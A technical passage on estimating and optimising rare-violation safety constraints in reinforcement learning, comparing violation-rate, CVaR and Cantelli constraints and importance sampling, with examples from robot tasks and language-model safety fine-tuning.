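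In the running example, $s$ is the positioning error $w$. Its average over violations is 3.37 and its mean square is 11.4, so $R=1.006$ and the relative variance of a single run is about 1,005. Getting the typical error down to 10%, a relative variance of 0.01, takes about 100,000 runs, of which about 100 are violations. At a violation rate of one in a million, collecting 100 violations takes 100 million runs.

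$R$ is close to 1 here because the example has only one parameter. Suppose the policy has 999 other parameters, each with independent standard normal noise and no effect on the margin. $S$ rises to 1,010 while $m$ stays the same, so $R$ rises to 89, and reducing the error in the whole gradient to 10% takes about 9 million runs.

### Rates, tails and moments

Other constraints use more of the batch. CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, depends on the worst $\varepsilon$ of runs whether or not they break the rule. The Cantelli bound, which Tangri and Calliess use to limit the violation rate, draws on every run with a non-zero cost. Let $f$ be the share of such runs. Their proposition gives the relative variance of each constraint's value and gradient, up to constant factors:

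| Constraint | Runs that contribute | Relative variance | Expected contributing runs out of 1,000, with $p=0.0005$, $\varepsilon=0.001$, $f=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation indicator | Violations | $1/(pN)$ | 0.5 |
| CVaR | The worst $\varepsilon$ of runs | $1/(\varepsilon N)$ | 1 |
| Cantelli bound | Runs with any cost | $1/(fN)$ | 400 |

The indicator gets noisier as the policy gets safer, even if the limit stays the same. If training brings the violation rate down from 0.001 to 0.0001, the indicator needs ten times as many runs for the same relative accuracy. CVaR at $\varepsilon=0.001$ doesn't need more runs, because it always uses the worst thousandth of them.

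The proposition covers unbiased estimates from $N$ independent runs with non-negative costs and a fixed policy. It also makes four assumptions:

- The cost limit and the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of the cost are positive, and no single cost value at that quantile has positive probability.
- Among contributing runs, the mean squared contribution is at most a fixed multiple of the squared mean, however small $p$, $\varepsilon$ or $f$ becomes. This keeps $R$ bounded.
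- The mean and second-moment terms of the Cantelli bound don't nearly cancel.
- The part of the constraint that comes from sampling stays in proportion to the distance from the limit. For the indicator, this means that the policy uses a fixed fraction of its permitted violation rate.

The last assumption applies only to the constraint's value, and it matters when the true violation rate is close to the limit. If the true rate is 0.0009 and the limit is 0.001, the gap is 0.0001, and it takes about 90,000 runs to reduce the typical error in the estimated rate to that size.

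CVaR can also do better than the table suggests when costs have an upper bound. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the worst costs all approach that bound, so the constraint's value becomes easier to estimate. The gradient does not become easier to estimate, because its relative variance is always at least $(1-\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon N)$.

The unbiased Cantelli estimate requires the unknown true mean cost. Tangri and Calliess use the sample mean instead and show that the resulting bias shrinks as $1/N$. In a simulated frozen lake where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, the measured relative variance rose for the indicator and CVaR as $\varepsilon$ shrank, but stayed flat for the Cantelli bound.

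That advantage disappears if only violations are penalized. With a yes-or-no judge, $f=p$, and the Cantelli bound depends on the same few answers as the indicator.

### A small gradient without noise

Even with the exact gradient, plain gradient descent with small steps in the running example without a task loss would take about seven times as long to cut the violation rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 as from 0.01 to 0.001. A larger safety weight compensates for this slowdown when the safety term's gradient shrinks about equally on all prompts. It doesn't help when the gradient is small on some prompts and large on others, because the weight multiplies both.

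Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, bound the gradient for a single prompt $x$. If $V(x)$ is the average reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers,

$$\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert\le 6L\gamma\,\sigma_r^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the answer's maximum length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the largest amount by which a small change in the parameters can move the model's raw token scores. The bound doesn't depend on $V(x)$, so the gradient is small whenever nearly all answers earn the same reward, even if that reward is terrible.

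For a yes-or-no reward, $\sigma_r=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p=0.001$ this is 0.032, and the bound is $0.6L\gamma$. A more direct argument gives a much smaller bound. The gradient of the violation rate is $pm$, and the gradient of an answer's log-probability has length at most $\sqrt2L\gamma$, so the gradient of the violation rate has length at most $\sqrt2L\gamma p$, or $0.0014L\gamma$.

The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by current standards, on seven text-generation datasets. Three datasets had many prompts on which the original model's rewards were low and nearly uniform. On one of them, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10 alone and 0.54 when the model was first trained on example answers.

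Those results could have come from noisy gradients or a failure to sample good answers. To rule this out, Razin, Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still improved very slowly on inputs with nearly uniform rewards, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. The small true gradient is therefore enough by itself to stall training. The model was almost always wrong in these experiments, so the results correspond to prompts that always produce violations rather than prompts that rarely do.

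### Why Adam doesn't repair the problem

Adam divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of its average recent squared gradient, so it would take practically the same steps if every gradient were a thousand times smaller. This doesn't help a prompt whose gradient is small compared with the others, because Adam divides after the program has added up the gradients from all prompts. A prompt that supplied a thousandth of the total before the division still supplies a thousandth afterwards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues used Adam throughout and still saw the slow learning. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 made the reward on NarrativeQA worse.

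Adam can't recover a missing signal either, since a safety gradient of zero stays zero after the division. Adam can also change the balance between the task and safety. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) noted that large, informative gradients that appear only in rare batches quickly lose influence in Adam's running averages. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes a related bias in predicting rare words. The divisor is largest just after a rare word appears and shrinks during the long gap before it appears again, so the many small gradients that lower the word's probability count for too much. A smaller learning rate doesn't remove the bias.

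Rare violations could have the same effect. Suppose the task pushes a parameter one way with a gradient of 1 at every step, and a violation pushes it back with a gradient of 1,000 once every 1,000 steps. Under plain gradient descent, the two cancel. With Adam's usual settings, the divisor averages over about 1,000 steps, and the task moves the parameter about 30% further between violations than each violation moves it back. If violations appear every ten steps, the imbalance is well under 1%, so the bias matters mainly when hundreds of steps pass between violations.

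### When near misses help

A surrogate can help with all three problems if it draws useful gradients from runs that didn't break the rule. In the running example, differentiating a sigmoid of width 0.2 cuts the relative variance of a single run from 1,005 to 110, although it makes the average gradient about two-thirds too large. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the informative data for training a self-driving car must include near misses as well as crashes, because training also needs examples of successful avoidance. They prove that discarding uninformative data would multiply the variance by the fraction of data kept, if the discarded gradients average to zero and are typically as large as the others. They acknowledge that it is difficult to identify which data are informative.

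A graded harm score can give GRPO a signal even when all 16 answers in a group are safe. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to improve the reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the reward's variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance a thousandfold multiplies this lower bound by ten. In some of the paper's experiments, training on a learned reward that separated answers more widely led to better results than training on the true reward. But when all 16 answers are clearly safe, their scores may differ only because of errors in the scorer. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, those errors then influence training as much as a real difference in safety would.

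Near misses help only if they are more common than violations and the parameter changes that prevent them also prevent violations. The second condition fails when violations have a different cause from near misses.

Suppose the robot normally aims at −4, where positioning errors take it into the zone about three times in 100,000 runs. On one run in 1,000, its camera fails and it drives 5 units into the zone. The total violation rate is about 0.00103. A surrogate trained on near misses makes the robot stop further back, but even if it aims at −6, the rate falls by only 3%. The near misses don't depend on the parameter that matters, which controls braking when the camera fails.

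That parameter gets a gradient only from runs in which the camera fails, and 37% of batches of 1,000 contain no such run. In a run where it does fail, a sigmoid of width 0.1 has practically no slope at a margin of 5, whereas a hinge has a slope of 1. If the camera never fails during training, no surrogate can teach the robot to brake without the camera, so the designer has to make failures more common in the training data, for example through importance sampling.

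Counting the runs above several margin thresholds helps to tell the two situations apart. In the original example, with the robot aiming at −3.09, about 1 run in 1,000 has a margin above 0, 5 have a margin above −0.5 and 18 have one above −1. The count should rise like this if violations are the extreme end of ordinary variation. With the faulty camera and an aim of −6, the count is about 1 in 1,000 at all three thresholds, so there are practically no near misses to learn from. A rising count doesn't prove a shared cause, since near misses and violations may still come from different situations. With a few dozen recorded violations, one can check this by comparing the average direction of $dg/d\theta$ over the violations with its average over the near misses.

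## Constraining the tail or the moments instead of the violation rate

When violations are rare, CVaR and the Cantelli bound can use more runs than the violation indicator does. Limiting either one also guarantees a violation rate of at most $\varepsilon$, but it rules out some policies that meet the original limit.

Let $C$ be the total cost of a run and $d$ the limit on that cost. The margin is $g=C-d$, and the violation rate is $\Pr(C>d)$.

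### The average of the worst runs

Computing CVaR directly means finding the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs and averaging their costs. A formula by the mathematicians Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev turns this into a minimisation:

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)=\min_\eta\left(\eta+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\right).$$

Raising $\eta$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also shrinks the second term by $\Pr(C>\eta)/\varepsilon$ times that amount, because every run whose cost is above $\eta$ now exceeds it by slightly less. The two changes cancel when $\Pr(C>\eta)=\varepsilon$, so the best $\eta$ is the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of the cost. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst runs exceed that quantile, and adding the quantile back gives their average cost.

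CVaR is the average cost of the worst runs, and the quantile is the lowest cost among them, so if CVaR is at most $d$, the quantile is too. At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs have a cost above the quantile, so at most that fraction have a cost above $d$.

The formula also shows why a limit on CVaR amounts to using the shifted hinge at its best width. For $\eta<d$, the requirement that the bracket be at most $d$ rearranges to

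$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(1+\frac{C-d}{\tau},\,0\right)\right]\le\varepsilon,\qquad \tau=d-\eta.$$

Minimising over $\eta$ therefore sets the width of the hinge. According to *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015), this hinge is the tightest convex bound in the sense that any other increasing convex function that never falls below the indicator lies on or above some rescaled copy of the hinge.

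Because $\eta$ is at a minimum, small changes in it have no first-order effect, so a program can hold it fixed and differentiate the rest. The pathwise gradient is then the average of $dC/d\theta$ over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. In the running example, with the margin as the cost, that gradient is 1 at every aiming point.

How much stricter a CVaR limit is than a limit on the violation rate depends on the tail. With normal positioning errors and a limit of one in a million, the robot has to aim at −4.95 instead of −4.75. But if the chance that a run's cost exceeds $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^2$, the average cost of the worst runs is twice the quantile, however small $\varepsilon$ is, and a policy that just meets the CVaR limit has a violation rate of $\varepsilon/4$. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves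 under certain conditions that, for small limits, a single constant essentially determines how conservative the CVaR version is. The paper also notes that the method can break down if costs can be infinite. If a crash is assigned an infinite cost, every policy with any chance of crashing has infinite CVaR.

The guarantee applies to the true CVaR, and *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes that relying on a CVaR computed from samples may not be safe. With 1,000 runs and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the sampled CVaR is the cost of the worst run. A robot that enters the forbidden zone once in 500 runs on average, twice as often as allowed, satisfies the sampled constraint in 14% of batches because those batches contain no violation.

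### The mean and the variance

Cantelli's inequality bounds the violation rate using only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. Let $\lambda=d-\mu$ be the distance from the mean to the limit, assumed positive (here $\lambda$ is not the multiplier). For any $u\ge0$, a run that costs at least $d$ has $(C-\mu+u)^2\ge(\lambda+u)^2$. The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level, so

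$$\Pr(C\ge d)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mu+u)^2\big]}{(\lambda+u)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(\lambda+u)^2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $u=\sigma^2/\lambda$, which gives

$$\Pr(C\ge d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

Requiring this bound to be at most $\varepsilon$ and rearranging gives the Cantelli constraint:

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\;\le\; d.$$

Tangri and Calliess point out that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter than this one. But it requires a very large margin at strict limits. The mean must lie 3 standard deviations below $d$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$, 7 when $\varepsilon=0.02$ and 31.6 when $\varepsilon=0.001$. In the running example, the robot would have to aim at −31.6, more than ten times as far back as necessary, because the bound allows for far heavier tails than a normal distribution has.

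### One set of costs under four tests

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 runs have a cost of 0, the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, and the budget is 25. The mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but the worst tenth of runs average 100. The standard deviation is 30, so the Cantelli level at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is also $10+3\times30=100$.

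| Test | Result with 10% costly runs | Largest share of costly runs that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 25 | 10, passes | 25% |
| Violation rate at most 10% | 10%, passes | 10% |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 25 | 100, fails | 2.5% |
| Cantelli level at most 25 | 100, fails | 0.66% |

The CVaR test is stricter than the violation-rate test here because each violation counts for four times the budget. If each violation counted for 1,000 instead, the highest violation rate that passes the CVaR test would drop to 0.25%.

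A policy can fail the Cantelli test without ever breaking the rule. Suppose half of the runs have a cost of 0, 40% have a cost of 10 and 10% have a cost of 24. No run exceeds 25 and the CVaR is 24, but the Cantelli level is 29. Any policy that passes the Cantelli test also passes the CVaR test, and any that passes the CVaR test meets the limit on the violation rate.

### Canary

Tangri and Calliess built the Cantelli constraint into CPO, the trust-region method, and called the result Canary. CPO can handle a mean cost because it is a sum over the steps of a run, but the variance also needs the average of $C^2$, which isn't such a sum. They solve this by tracking the cost $y_t$ that the run has accumulated before step $t$. Without discounting,

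$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$. For steps that cost 1, 2 and 3, the terms are 1, 8 and 27, which add up to $6^2=36$. A step therefore adds more to the total when the run has already been expensive, and the policy receives $y_t$ as an input so that it can become more careful.

If a single trust-region step can satisfy both the Cantelli constraint and the mean-cost limit, Canary takes the step with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy both. If a step can satisfy only the mean-cost limit, Canary lowers the value of the Cantelli constraint as far as possible while staying within that limit. Otherwise, it lowers the mean cost.

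They tested Canary with a violation limit of 2%, using 30 random seeds in each of three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a battery budget. In PointGoal, a robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards. IcyLake is the frozen lake. The table shows the violation rate over the second half of training, the share of seeds whose rate was at most 2%, and the average return (total reward). PPO had no safety constraint, CPO limited the violation indicator, and the other two methods limited CVaR.

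| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| PPO | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every task, but it gave up a lot of return. On PointGoal, it earned 4.0, compared with 69 for unconstrained PPO. PPO broke the rule in half of its PointGoal runs, so a return of 69 may be impossible within the limit. Some of the loss on EcoAnt looks avoidable, because Canary's violation rate there was a tenth of the limit, while CPO earned two and a half times the return with a rate only slightly above it. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO stayed within the limit on as many seeds as Canary, and its return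 was higher, but the difference is within the noise.

Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain CPPO's weak results. Tangri and Calliess searched over settings only for CPPO, and all 12 they tried on IcyLake ended with violation rates of 32% to 37%.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary seed failed the Cantelli constraint. The mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, instead of the required 7. Cantelli's inequality then guarantees only that the violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%, so the low rates in the table are experimental results that the inequality doesn't guarantee. The paper's theorem on how far a single update can overshoot doesn't guarantee them either, because its bound grows without limit as the discount factor on costs approaches 1, the value used in the experiments.

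Assuming a normal distribution would greatly underestimate the violation rates in the same measurements. A normally distributed cost with those means and standard deviations would exceed the limit about once in a billion runs on EcoAnt and once in ten million on PointGoal. The actual violation rates were about 2 million times higher on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher on PointGoal.

Canary's gradients are stable only when costs are dense, meaning that many runs have some cost even when they don't break the rule. A yes-or-no judge doesn't provide such costs.

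### When stronger constraints do not help

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail is under standard methods. They tested five algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per run. CVaR, calculated as the average cost of the worst 10 of 100 test runs, ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

Most of these policies also exceeded the cost budget on average. Of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, only CPO on the PointGoal1 task stayed within it, with a mean cost of 19. Its CVaR was 139, and its return was only 2.9. The best algorithms had returns of about 25, but their mean costs were around 50.

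They then tried four families of stronger constraints:

- Feasibility gating trains a network to predict whether a state leads to a violation, and in most versions pursues reward only where it predicts none.
- Budget as state tells the policy how much of its budget remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
- A tail-driven multiplier follows the costs of the ten latest runs, using their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
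- A quantile critic predicts the distribution of future costs for each state and action, and penalises the upper part of it.

None of them brought the tail within budget on PointGoal1. As the penalties became stronger, return fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The multiplier and quantile-critic methods failed in the same way on PointButton1, a button-pressing task, where CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. Each of the 38 training runs used a different configuration and a single seed, so the evidence covers many configurations but is weak for any one of them.

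Locomotion tasks with a speed limit gave the opposite result. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours actions that may have high reward and low cost. It kept CVaR within budget on every seed for three of the four simulated bodies, and on four of five seeds for the other. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it had a return of 2,868 and a CVaR of zero, while a standard multiplier method had a return of 3,255 and a CVaR of 597. OQ-SAC and the two standard methods in the comparison failed on all four navigation tasks.

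The success on locomotion didn't depend on constraining the tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the mean cost was also safe on every seed for HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two bodies tested. Training a standard method with a mean-cost target of 5 or 10 instead of 25 also produced safe tails on both bodies, though with only one seed each. Lowering the mean-cost target is therefore an easy first thing to try.

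Rare signals can't explain the failure on navigation, because the mean cost there was about 50 per run, so almost every batch contains plenty of information about which actions incur costs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on feasibility, meaning whether policies can reliably produce runs that are both safe and useful. Under OQ-SAC, 100% of HalfCheetah runs stayed within budget with a high return. On PointButton1, only 7% of runs stayed within budget, and on PointGoal2, a version of PointGoal1 with more hazards, the safe runs earned almost no reward. If no policy within reach is both safe and useful, a more accurate gradient only leads sooner to a policy that does nothing. The remedy then has to make a safe and useful policy possible, for instance through better sensors, a slower robot or an easier task.

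However, failing to find a safe policy doesn't prove that none exists. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the two could be responsible. Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed:

| Hazards | Return | Runs within budget | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
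| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Even with a single hazard, the tail exceeded the budget. A robot can presumably drive round one hazard, so this failure looks more like a limitation of the training than of the task. The weight on cost was also the same in all five tests, and a larger weight might have kept the tail within budget in the easiest setting. With two hazards, 94% of runs were within budget, but the rest had such high costs that CVaR was nearly five times the budget, so the share of safe runs isn't a sufficient measure.

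### Penalising disagreement about cost

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) addresses the tail more indirectly. It trains five networks to predict the future cost of an action, each on a different random selection of the data, and penalises actions on which the predictions disagree. The penalty is calculated with Bachelier's option-pricing formula, but with the paper's settings this reduces to 0.0144 times the standard deviation of the five predictions. The method also applies a multiplier to the average cost.

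They compared BCPPO with six other methods on five robot tasks, with five seeds each. Every action had a small cost, plus an occasional spike. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO on any task. On Push1, where a robot pushes a box, BCPPO did best on both measures, with a return of 0.72 and a tail cost of 0.20 per step. The next-best figures were 0.41 and 0.28, from two different methods.

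On the other tasks, the choice of method depends on how much return matters relative to tail cost. On Goal1, a method that directly gives more weight to the highest-cost runs had less than a third of BCPPO's tail cost (0.053 against 0.173) with nearly the same return. On Hopper, another method had four times BCPPO's return, with a tail cost of 0.016 against 0.013. Each policy's tail cost was the highest cost in 20 test runs, so it is a noisy measure.

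The disagreement penalty may not be what lowered the tail. If an action causes a crash half the time and appears often in the training data, all five networks can agree on its average cost, so the penalty disappears even though the action is risky. The penalty also has no effect while the multiplier is zero, and on Ant the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of logged updates. When Hou and colleagues removed the penalty in separate tests on three tasks, the effect on the tail varied by task. Removing a safeguard in the multiplier's controller raised the average tail cost in all three, from 0.41 to 0.67 in the worst case. Disagreement rose in regions deliberately removed from the training data, so it is better evidence of missing data than of a dangerous tail.

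### Comparing whole cost distributions

Language-model training can also target the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of answers rather than the average over all answers. This makes bad answers count for more but doesn't set a limit on them.

Chittepu and colleagues add a constraint that compares the model's costs with those of a reference model, here the model before reinforcement learning. The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance: at every quantile, from the mildest answers to the worst, the new model's cost is no higher than the reference's. Writing $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\theta(q)$ for the two models' costs at quantile $q$, their method, RAD, requires

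$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement and the weights $w(q)$ determine which quantiles matter most. Equal weights treat all answers alike, and weights only on the top tenth correspond to CVaR.

This constraint doesn't enforce dominance, because it adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile that gets worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is 0 on 90% of answers and 5 on the rest, while the new model's is −20 on 90% and 50 on the rest. With equal weights, the left side is $0.9\times20=18$, so the new model satisfies the constraint at $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments, even though the cost of the worst answers rose from 5 to 50. With CVaR weights, the left side is 0 and the new model fails the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk requires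 the ignored increases to vanish, which they say typically happens as training converges.

Quantiles of a sampled batch aren't directly differentiable with respect to the model's parameters, so the method uses a score-function estimator. An answer gets credit for each quantile at or above its cost, in proportion to how much lowering that quantile would help satisfy the constraint. These proportions are computed from a smoothed version of the integral.

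They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and compared RAD with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost. The first results column below gives the share of answers the cost model scored as safe. The second compares each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench's harmful requests, using GPT-4o-mini to judge which answer was less harmful.

| Training method | Answers scored as safe | HarmBench: better / tied / worse than Safe RLHF |
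|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, 90% quantile only | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR of the worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

The cost model that scored these answers also supplied the training signal, so the HarmBench column is better evidence. There, exponential weighting, which gives more weight to worse answers, has a modest advantage, and the difference for CVaR is well within the variation between seeds. According to the learned reward model, CVaR weighting also made answers less helpful than Safe RLHF's, while exponential weighting left helpfulness about the same.

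The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the two methods also use different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Comparing versions of RAD avoids this problem. Moving from equal weights to CVaR weights raised the share of answers scored as safe from 92% to 97%, although the equal-weights figure varied by about 5 points between seeds. So the improvement probably came from emphasizing the worst answers rather than from comparing whole distributions.

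An unsafe-answer rate of 3% is still 30 times a limit of one in a thousand. Applying CVaR to the worst thousandth of answers instead of the worst tenth would match that limit, but then only about one answer in a batch of 1,000 would contribute to the constraint's gradient.

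## Learning from violations that ordinary batches miss

When only one outcome in a thousand contributes to the gradient, a program can sample such outcomes more often and correct for the oversampling. It can also calculate their probability from a description of the process that produces them, without sampling any.

### Sampling violations on purpose

Importance sampling draws outcomes from a second distribution, the proposal $q$, in which violations are common. With $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the original probability of an outcome and $I(y)$ for its verdict, the violation rate is

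$$p(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,I(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\,I(y).$$

On the right, $\theta$ appears only in $\pi_\theta$, so differentiating gives

$$\nabla p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[W(y)\,I(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],\qquad W(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}.$$

This is the score-function estimator with one extra factor, the weight $W$. If the proposal makes an outcome 100 times as likely, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/100. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every violation that the original distribution can. The same weights work for the pathwise gradient of a surrogate. The task loss still requires ordinary outcomes, so a training program would draw two batches at each step.

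In the running example, the robot aims 3.09 units short of the forbidden zone. Suppose the simulator instead draws the stopping point $x$ from a normal distribution centred on the boundary, at 0. The weight is then

$$W(x)=e^{-3.09x-4.77}.$$

A run that stops just inside the zone has a weight of 0.0084, and one that stops a full unit inside has a weight of 0.0004.

| | Ordinary sampling | Proposal centred on the boundary |
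|---|---|---|
| Runs that break the rule | 0.1% | 50% |
| Relative variance of the gradient, one run | 1,005 | 3.2 |
| Runs needed for a typical error of 10% | about 100,000 | about 320 |

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the ideal proposal for estimating the violation rate $p$. This proposal draws only violations, in proportion to their original probabilities, so every weight equals $p$ and a single draw gives the exact rate. For the gradient, the ideal proposal is proportional to $I(y)\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\rVert\,\pi_\theta(y)$. In the running example, every run drawn from it contributes exactly 0.0034, the true derivative. Neither proposal can be used in practice, because making its probabilities add up to 1 requires a sum over all violations, which is the unknown quantity.

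Even the ideal proposal removes only the noise that comes from violations being rare. With 999 extra parameters that don't affect the margin, it cuts the runs needed for a 10% error in the whole gradient from 9 million to about 8,800. That is still far more than 320, because the extra parameters add noise to every violation.

A proposal designed to estimate the probability of a violation can sometimes be used for the gradient too. In *Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Gradient Estimation*, Bai, He and colleagues (2022) study normal noise and piecewise-linear margins. They place one normal distribution at the most likely point of each violating region and mix them with equal weights. This proposal was already known to be efficient for the probability, and they prove that it is also efficient for the gradient. In one example, with an event rarer than one in a million, the ratio of the variance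 of a single-draw gradient to the square of the expected loss was about 79 with the proposal and 19 million without it.

*Efficient Optimization Procedures for CVaR-Constrained Optimization with Regularly Varying Risk Factors* (Senapati, Blanchet and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a whole optimisation with a limit on CVaR. It proves that the number of gradient steps needed for a given relative accuracy doesn't depend on how strict the limit is. The proof covers convex problems with heavy-tailed losses and assumes that a good proposal is available at every point the optimiser visits, which is usually the hard part.

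### What a poor proposal does

A proposal that produces almost only violations can still be worse than ordinary sampling for estimating the violation rate. Suppose the simulator centres the stopping point 4 units inside the zone. More than 99.9% of runs are then violations, but the relative variance is about 8,200 per run, compared with 999 for ordinary sampling. Two thirds of the robot's real violations stop less than 0.31 units inside the zone, but 92% of batches of 1,000 from this proposal contain no runs that stop there. When such a run does appear, its weight is between 3 and 25, so it alone adds between 0.003 and 0.025 to the estimate, when the true rate is 0.001.

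A proposal can also be too narrow. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that, when the noise and the proposal are both normal, the estimate has finite variance if the proposal's variance is more than half the original variance in every direction. Because the robot's violations cluster just past the boundary, a normal distribution fitted to them has a variance of 0.07, compared with 1 for the original noise. It fails this condition, and the estimate has infinite variance.

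But infinite variance isn't always a practical problem. The narrow proposal almost never draws the deepest violations, but these make up only about 1% of the total, so most batches of 1,000 come within a few percent of the true rate. Lorek and colleagues also warn that finite variance doesn't ensure accurate estimates from a limited number of draws. For example, the proposal centred 4 units inside the zone meets the condition but is useless.

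The worst errors occur when the proposal doesn't account for a cause of failure. For the robot whose camera fails on one run in 1,000, if the designer makes only large positioning errors more common, many batches of 1,000 still contain no camera failure. Those batches give a violation rate of about 0.00003, with a small error bar, when the true rate is 0.00103. Corso and colleagues describe the same weakness in automated searches for failures, which can repeatedly find a single type. Their remedy is to learn several proposals and divide by the average probability across those proposals when computing the weights.

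Mixing in the original distribution limits the damage. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the draws come from $\pi_\theta$ and the rest from a proposal $q_1$, then

$$W=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\alpha\,\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\,q_1}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, no weight exceeds 10. The mixture needs at most about ten times as many draws as ordinary sampling even if $q_1$ is terrible, and if $q_1$ is good, its mean squared contribution is at most 11% higher than sampling from $q_1$ alone. Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling, and *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning to keep the variance of the weights bounded. Defensive sampling doesn't help find the camera failure any sooner, because runs with that failure still appear no more often than they did originally.

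Importance sampling gets harder as runs get longer. Corso and colleagues point out that the physics of the environment cancels out of the weight, leaving a product of one probability ratio per action. Products of many ratios vary widely. If the proposal shifts the mean of a standard normal variable by 0.3, and that variable doesn't affect whether a violation occurs, the mean squared weight rises by 9%. With 100 such variables, it rises about 8,100-fold. Liu and Feng say this growth is why most importance-sampling tests of self-driving cars cover only short stretches of road with few other vehicles.

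### Learning the proposal

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by working up to violations through near misses. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch from the current proposal and sort the outcomes by margin.
2. Set a cut-off $c$ that the top 10% exceed, or set it to zero if more than 10% already break the rule.
3. Choose the new proposal that maximises $\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{g_i>c\}\,W_i\log q(y_i)$.

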